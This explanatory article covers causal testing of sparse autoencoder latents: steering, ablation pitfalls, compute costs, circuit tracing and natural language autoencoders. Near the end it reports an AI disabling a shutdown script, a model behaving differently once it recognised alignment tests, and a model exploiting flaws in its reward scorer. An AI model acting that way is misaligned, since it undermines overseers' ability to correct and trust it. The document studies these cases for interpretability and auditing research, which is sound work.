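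The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, since the LoRA scores came from the concepts in *AxBench*. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, perhaps because simple topics such as "baseball" are easier to write about, and LoRA might have too. Steering became only slightly worse when Jørgensen and Hansen stopped selecting latents for their likely effect on the output and relied only on the match with the tags. This result matters more for whether labels can be trusted, because it means the text that activated these latents was a good guide to what they did.

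Later work steers with combinations of latents rather than single ones. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, estimated how often each latent is active on texts of a desired type, then combined many dictionary directions into a vector that should bring the model's latents closer to those frequencies. The model had to write a question about a topic, and the vector had to make it a particular kind of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. On Gemma-2-9B, vectors built from 100 latents beat a written instruction for five of the seven kinds. However, each steering score was the best over a range of strengths, while the written instruction had no strength to adjust. Stronger steering also made the text less fluent.

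How well steering works compared with prompting matters much more for controlling a model than for learning what a latent represents. Developers have trained these models to follow prompts, while Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a kind of controlled damage. A latent could represent a feature perfectly and still steer the output poorly, or steer it well without being a unit of the model's own computation.

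### When other parts take over

The circuit for names in GPT-2 includes three name mover heads and eight backup heads. The backup heads contribute little in a normal run but start copying the name when a researcher ablates the main heads. Ablating the main heads therefore damages the answer much less than their normal contribution would suggest.

The same can happen with latents that do the same job at the same time. Suppose two latents each have the value 1 and add to a logit according to

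contribution = min(4, 4z₁ + 4z₂)

The contribution is 4 when both latents are active, and it stays at 4 when a researcher removes either one. It drops to 0 only when both are gone. Testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. If a latent fails an ablation test, a researcher can conclude only that the model can do without it as long as everything else remains in place. This could be why Menon and colleagues' counter had no effect.

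Researchers can reduce the problem by editing several units at once. Makelov and colleagues edited all the heads at one stage of the circuit together because changing a single head had a weaker effect. But this method requires researchers to know which units belong together, and the circuit for names is unusual because others had already worked this out.

### Edits that push activations outside their normal range

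An edit can produce the expected output through a mechanism that the model never uses on real text. Suppose an MLP neuron computes ReLU(d · x − 5) and makes the word "bridge" more likely when active, but d · x never exceeds 4 on real text, so the neuron always outputs 0 there. If a researcher steers along d until d · x reaches 10, the neuron outputs 5 and the model starts to mention bridges. The experiment seems to confirm that the model uses d to represent bridges, although the neuron plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

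Ablation can have the same problem. Latents are often zero, but the Golden Gate Bridge latent may never be zero on text about the bridge.

Interchange uses values from a real run, but copying only part of an activation can still create a combination that doesn't occur naturally. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always zero on real text, although a positive value would make a later layer produce a plural verb. A researcher takes the activation's component along the direction (0.71, 0.71) from a plural sentence at (1, 0) and swaps it into a singular one at (−1, 0). This gives (0, 1), and because the second number is now positive, the model switches to a plural verb. The test appears to succeed, even though neither number influences the verb on real text. Researchers have known of such cases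 since 2023 and still disagree about how often they arise by accident.

Grant and colleagues showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that many common interventions push activations outside their natural distribution. This is harmless when the change lies in directions that later layers ignore, but it can activate hidden pathways like the silent neuron above. They reduced the problem in some simple settings by training interventions to stay closer to natural activations, but they had no general method for telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

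*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) studied the problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' answers. When an edit produced the expected answer, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and checked whether the answer changed back. If it did, the edit had worked for the wrong reason, because it depended on the planted pathways.

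Rejecting edits that take the activation far from any natural one did not work as a safeguard. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation picked out the misleading edits with an AUC of only 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing, so the misleading edits were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others. Liu and Chen suggest that small changes could tip the decision through the planted pathways, while edits that used the model's own mechanism often had to be larger.

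Examining what happened after the edit worked better. The researchers held every later neuron within the range it has in normal runs that end in the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This identified misleading edits with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway had driven individual neurons out of their normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Later layers may also compensate for this restriction, which makes the measurement less exact.

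The planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it happens. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful edits of the standard kinds relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. That is reassuring, but the same check missed almost all of the planted cases in which only the combination of neuron activations was unusual. Liu and Chen didn't edit SAE latents, and their largest changes were about five times the average difference between two groups of inputs, so the low rate may not hold for a latent set to ten times its highest natural value.

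### Steering that works for a different reason

Critics of SAEs point out that steering can work merely because a latent's direction is close to one the model uses. The two don't have to be very close. If a latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the direction the model uses for a concept, steering by 50 units moves the activation 10 units along the model's direction. The output may then match the label even though most of the latent's direction is unrelated to the concept.

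A strong enough push along a latent's direction can steer the model toward a concept even if that direction is hardly more similar to the concept's direction than chance. Jørgensen and Hansen tried strengths of 100 to 575 in Gemma-2-9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions. Two random unit vectors in that many dimensions typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.017, so a push of 575 along one moves the activation nearly 10 units along the other. The push also disturbs thousands of other directions, and the model may well produce nonsense before it mentions the concept. But if researchers try many strengths and report the best result, they should also test random directions of the same length and latents with unrelated labels to see how often those succeed.

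It also helps to test small changes, such as raising a latent's value from 2 to 3 when both values fall within the range it takes on real text. If the latent still has its supposed effect, the effect probably reflects something the model does normally. It is just as important to measure what else changes. A latent for blue squares would make a model write about blue things, and a researcher who checked only for the colour would mislabel it. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs matched fully trained ones on causal editing, which is another reason not to conclude too much from a successful edit.

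### Searches that can find almost anything

Some methods search for the direction to edit instead of taking it from an SAE. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a hypothesis about the quantities a model computes, such as the sum inside the brackets. It adjusts a direction, or a small set of directions, until swapping values along them gives the answers the hypothesis predicts. Because DAS is trained on causal effects, it avoids the SAE's problem of learning patterns that the model doesn't use. But its training doesn't favor the model's normal mechanism over any other that gives the right answers. In Liu and Chen's experiments with "he" and "she", 81 to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly from planted pathways that drove neurons outside their normal range. On GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all successes to less than 5%.

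A flexible enough search can find structure where there is none. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that a method allowed to transform activations in sufficiently complicated ways can match any network to any algorithm. DAS is more limited because it uses only rotations, but a wide layer of a randomly initialized network still contains so many directions that intervening on some of them will produce the right outputs on a small set of examples. Researchers therefore run the same search on a random network for comparison. They also test the result on kinds of input that the search didn't use, where directions from random networks usually fail.

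Such accidents are less likely with SAE latents, because training fixes their directions before anyone chooses a task. Searching through a large dictionary brings back some of the risk, as it does in sparse probing. It is safer to choose the latent and its label using one kind of evidence and test them with another. For example, Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to tags using only the text of the posts and then steered with them, which makes their success harder to attribute to chance.

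## The cost of causal testing

Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma-2-9B with at most 550 latents, up to 50 for each of 11 forums. Even the smallest dictionary that Google's *Gemma Scope* lists for the same model has 16,384 latents, and it covers only one layer. To test a whole dictionary, researchers need the dictionary, runs in which they edit latents, suitable prompts, and a way to judge what changed.

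### Training the dictionaries

Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs. Shi and colleagues report that training them took over 20% of GPT-3's training computation, and Google DeepMind (2024) puts it at about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²². A cloud chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, half its theoretical maximum, would need 175,000 hours. At $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, that would cost $210,000 to $350,000.

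This estimate leaves out the cost of running Gemma 2 to produce the activations and of storing them, which took about 20 pebibytes of disk space. It also assumes 16-bit arithmetic, and it would be higher with 32-bit.

A single SAE for a research project takes far less compute, about 12 hours on one A100, a common data-centre chip. But a careful study also needs the three partly random baselines that Korznikov and colleagues recommend. Training all four with three random seeds each means twelve SAEs and about 144 hours.

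Any number of researchers can use a published dictionary. *Gemma Scope 2* provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. However, researchers have to train new dictionaries for each new family of models, because a dictionary describes the activations of the model it came from.

### Counting the runs

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers. With 16,384 latents per layer, there are 425,984 latents to test, and ablating each one on 100 prompts takes about 43 million runs.

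This is feasible because the model is small, with 2.6 billion parameters. A run takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a 100-token prompt takes about 5.2 × 10¹¹ operations. The table uses the same chip speed and prices as before.

| Edits to test | Number of edits | Runs on 100 prompts | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every latent in the model | 425,984 | 43 million | 62 | about $100 |
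| Every pair in one layer | 134 million | 13.4 billion | 19,400 | $23,000 to $39,000 |
| Every pair in the model | 91 billion | 9.1 trillion | 13 million | $16 million to $26 million |

Real experiments are less efficient than this, but even at ten times the price, a university group could afford to ablate every latent in Gemma-2-2B one at a time. Doing the same for larger models would take far more compute. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million latents in use for a single layer, so testing each one on 100 prompts would take 1.2 billion runs of a much bigger model.

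Pairs matter because the effect of removing two latents together may differ from the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = effect of ablating both − effect of ablating the first − effect of ablating the second

In the earlier example of two latents that do the same job, the interaction is 4 − 0 − 0 = 4. The interaction is negative when the contribution requires both latents, as with 4 × min(z₁, z₂). With both at 1, ablating either one removes 4 points, and so does ablating both. The interaction is then 4 − 4 − 4 = −4, and adding up the single effects would credit the latents with 8 points when together they contribute only 4.

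Removing latents in pairs may not be enough. GPT-2's circuit for names has eight backup heads, and if latents have as many substitutes, a researcher would need to remove larger groups. A layer with 16,384 latents has 733 billion possible groups of three.

### Finding inputs and judging outputs

Ablating a latent has no effect where it is inactive, so 100 random prompts are too few to test a rare one. If a latent is active on one token in 100,000, finding 100 examples requires about ten million tokens of text. This takes little compute per latent, because a single pass through the text can collect examples for all of them.

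Interchange also needs matched pairs of prompts. To test a latent that supposedly represents deception, someone has to decide what the honest counterpart of each prompt is, and the result depends on that decision.

A test on a single prompt is also weak evidence about other prompts. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) points out that patching describes the connections between latents only for a given input, while averaging over many inputs hides effects that matter on individual inputs. For example, a latent that changes a logit by 4 on 1% of prompts and by nothing on the rest has an average effect of 0.04.

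Small effects take more prompts to detect. Cho and colleagues found that ablating a latent for a common noun changed the noun's logit by an average of −0.063. If one such latent had this average effect, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, a test would need about 250 prompts to put the average two standard errors from zero. As in sparse probing, searching many latents also produces false positives. Testing all 425,984 latents at a 5% threshold would produce about 21,000 of them if no latent had any effect.

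Judging the results costs almost nothing if the measure is a logit difference. But steering experiments produce text that a person or a language model has to read. At a tenth of a cent per answer, grading 43 million answers would cost $43,000, hundreds of times as much as the ablation runs.

Evaluation can take more compute than training, even in ordinary research. According to Shi and colleagues, running SAEBench on one dictionary takes about 110 minutes on a consumer graphics card, plus 152 minutes of set-up. Chanin's check of the benchmark used 500 to 650 hours on H100 chips for evaluation and about 84 for training SAEs.

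### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating the effects of all the latents together. It treats the output measure as if it changed in a straight line with each latent's value:

estimated indirect effect = (normal value − new value) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the measure rises as the latent's value rises. Because editing latent i moves the activation only along its dictionary direction dᵢ, this gradient is the dot product of dᵢ with the measure's gradient with respect to the whole activation. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the activation gradients at every layer. If the dot product is 0.5 and the latent's value is 3, setting the latent to zero lowers the measure by an estimated 1.5.

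Each pair of prompts needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two more runs. For 100 pairs, the total is equivalent to 400 runs instead of 43 million.

The method fails where the straight line is a poor approximation. Suppose a latent has the value 1, and consider three ways in which it might contribute to a logit:

| Contribution | Gradient at z = 1 | Estimated effect of ablation | True effect |
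|---|---|---|---|
| 3z | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| min(4, 8z) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| ReLU(10z − 9) | 10 | 10 | 1 |

In the second row, the contribution has already reached its maximum, so a small change in the latent makes no difference and the estimate misses an important latent. In the third row, the latent is just above a threshold, and the estimate is ten times too high.

Integrated gradients reduce these errors by averaging the gradient at several points between the old value and the new one. With ten evenly spaced points, all three estimates in the table become correct, but the method needs ten backward passes. If all the latents in a layer move towards zero together, the method can also detect some redundancy. It gives each of the two latents that do the same job an effect of 2. But it would give the same result for two latents that each contribute 2 independently, so a researcher cannot use it to determine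 what would happen if only one were missing. Arora and colleagues also found integrated gradients noisy and computationally demanding in deep models.

Gradients only estimate a latent's effect, so researchers can use them to shortlist latents and then ablate them. Shortlisting a latent by mistake adds a few extra runs, but researchers never test a latent whose effect is wrongly estimated as zero.

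### Testing one circuit at a time

Researchers can also limit testing to one behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) estimated every latent's effect on a task such as verb agreement and kept only the latents whose effect exceeded a threshold. They included each SAE's reconstruction error as an extra unit so that the rest of the network still received the whole activation. They then ran a sufficiency test on the resulting circuit and defined its faithfulness as the share of the model's normal performance that it preserved.

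In Pythia-70M, circuits of about 100 latents accounted for most of the behaviour on verb agreement, while accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons. However, Shi and colleagues note that the circuits Marks's team interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Removing the error units for the residual stream also severely disrupted the model, so the latents that people could interpret depended on error units that they couldn't.

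In tests by Arora and colleagues, MLP neurons did about as well as SAE latents. Using neurons instead would remove the need to train an SAE, but it would not reduce the number of units to test, because Llama 3.1 8B has slightly more neurons than the Gemma example has latents.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes two further ways to reduce the work. The first is to place SAEs only at intervals in the residual stream instead of at every layer. The second is to train a mask that selects which latents to keep, which found circuits more effectively than setting a threshold on gradient estimates. Training the mask evaluates latents together, so it can take some interactions into account. However, SAEs placed at intervals don't show what happens between the chosen layers, and a mask trained on one task may select latents that work only on the prompts used in training.

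*Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, traces a model's computation one prompt at a time. It replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The resulting attribution graph shows how strongly each active latent influences the others and the output. Error units supply whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The method holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

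In an 18-layer model with 10 million latents, 61% of the influence from input to output, weighted by path strength, passed only through latents. The other 39% passed through at least one error unit. In a separate study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to quantify precisely.

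The method takes a lot of human time. A practised reader usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph overall, and checking that understanding by intervention takes longer. The method has nevertheless spread beyond Anthropic. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode.

### Screening latents before testing them

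Another way to save is to discard unpromising latents using only their activations. In Enkhbayar's knockoff method, a latent's score W is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its artificial copy's weight. If a latent has no connection of its own to the label, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore indicates how many of the large positive ones are flukes. The method picks the lowest threshold t for which

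(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed, so at most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or below.

Screening the 512 latents down to 129 avoids about three quarters of the later tests. Enkhbayar had already made a larger cut by keeping only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, which excluded over 98% of the dictionary without any test of relevance. The excluded latents must have included many that are rarely active. The screen also measures a latent's association with the label rather than its effect on the model, so it could reject a latent that changes the output but tracks the label poorly, and pass one that has no effect on the output.

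A better screen would use the model's weights. In the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary. If it holds up, researchers could rank every latent in a dictionary before running any prompts.

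AI agents reduce the human work in causal testing, but not the number of runs. They can propose a label, write prompts to test it and revise it when the test fails, as in the neuron study by Tigges and colleagues. Where they look still affects the result. When Anthropic asked agents to find out why a model misbehaved, those that could search only its pretraining data did better than those that could search all of its training data. The explanation was in the pretraining data, but agents with access to everything mostly searched data from the later stages of training.

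### How research groups have responded

Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided that SAEs did not justify the work going into them. Nanda's (2025) talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes a move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on problems where researchers can measure progress. The post behind the talk, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends choosing a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for the real safety goal, and then trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning.

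The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thinks it measured the wrong thing. It compared designs by reconstruction error and sparsity without knowing how much error was acceptable for any purpose. It learned more from practical tests, such as the probes for harmful requests. The team still considers SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a hidden goal or signs that a model plans ahead.

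In one of the main examples, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on a set of alignment tests, partly because it often recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than simple steering.

Anthropic has continued to develop SAEs, and the June edition of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a version that works on averages over whole turns of a conversation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another Anthropic tool, which replaces the list of latents with ordinary text. One language model turns an activation into a written explanation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards both models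 for accurate reconstruction, and their reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This design doesn't assume that features are directions or that few of them are active, so it could in principle reveal information that an SAE's sum of directions would miss. But without the limits those assumptions impose, the model that writes the explanation can also infer and describe things that aren't in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations often contain false statements about the input text, such as references to a source it never mentions. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

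The explanations therefore need independent evidence, just as SAE labels do. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and Russian kept appearing in the explanations before any obvious cue in the prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and then found some with an English prompt but an answer still in the original language. They also tested explanations by intervention. When the model seemed to be planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the explanation to say "mouse", converted the difference into a steering vector and added it to the activation. This worked about half the time.

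The method also requires a lot of compute. Training a natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, after an initial stage of supervised training. Each explanation is about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer conversations.

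Their strongest evidence that a natural language autoencoder can be worth the money comes from the auditing task. The audited model had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover this without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its autoencoder started as a copy of the audited model, which had read documents about those flaws, while the SAE had learned only from activations on general text. The choice of layer also mattered, as the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer did not mention the scoring system.

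### Is the cost worth paying?

The best argument for simpler tools is that they often answer the question. Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This was also a causal test, but it changed only the prompt, so it required no dictionary or access to activations.

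Prompts and probes work best when a researcher already has a hypothesis. SAEs and natural language autoencoders can suggest one, and testing it takes little compute. One hundred runs of Gemma-2-2B take about half a second of chip time by the earlier estimate. Relying on a wrong hypothesis can be far worse than spending that compute, for instance if a developer uses a latent to detect harmful requests and it responds only to their usual wording.

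Some critics think the pragmatic programme gives up too much. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have planned the most important scientific breakthroughs by asking in advance how they would be useful. The post says this may be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many probably do so already. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that a natural language autoencoder can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. He wants the field to commit either to understanding models or to improving measurable results.

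How much testing is enough depends on the claim. A researcher needs a few hundred runs and some controls to show that a latent contributes to one behaviour on one kind of prompt. Showing that a model has *no* mechanism for deceiving its users would require testing latents in combination, covering inputs that nobody has thought of yet, and accounting for whatever the dictionary leaves out. No group has enough computing power to test the combinations in a large model, and more computing power would not solve the problems of unforeseen inputs and gaps in the dictionary.
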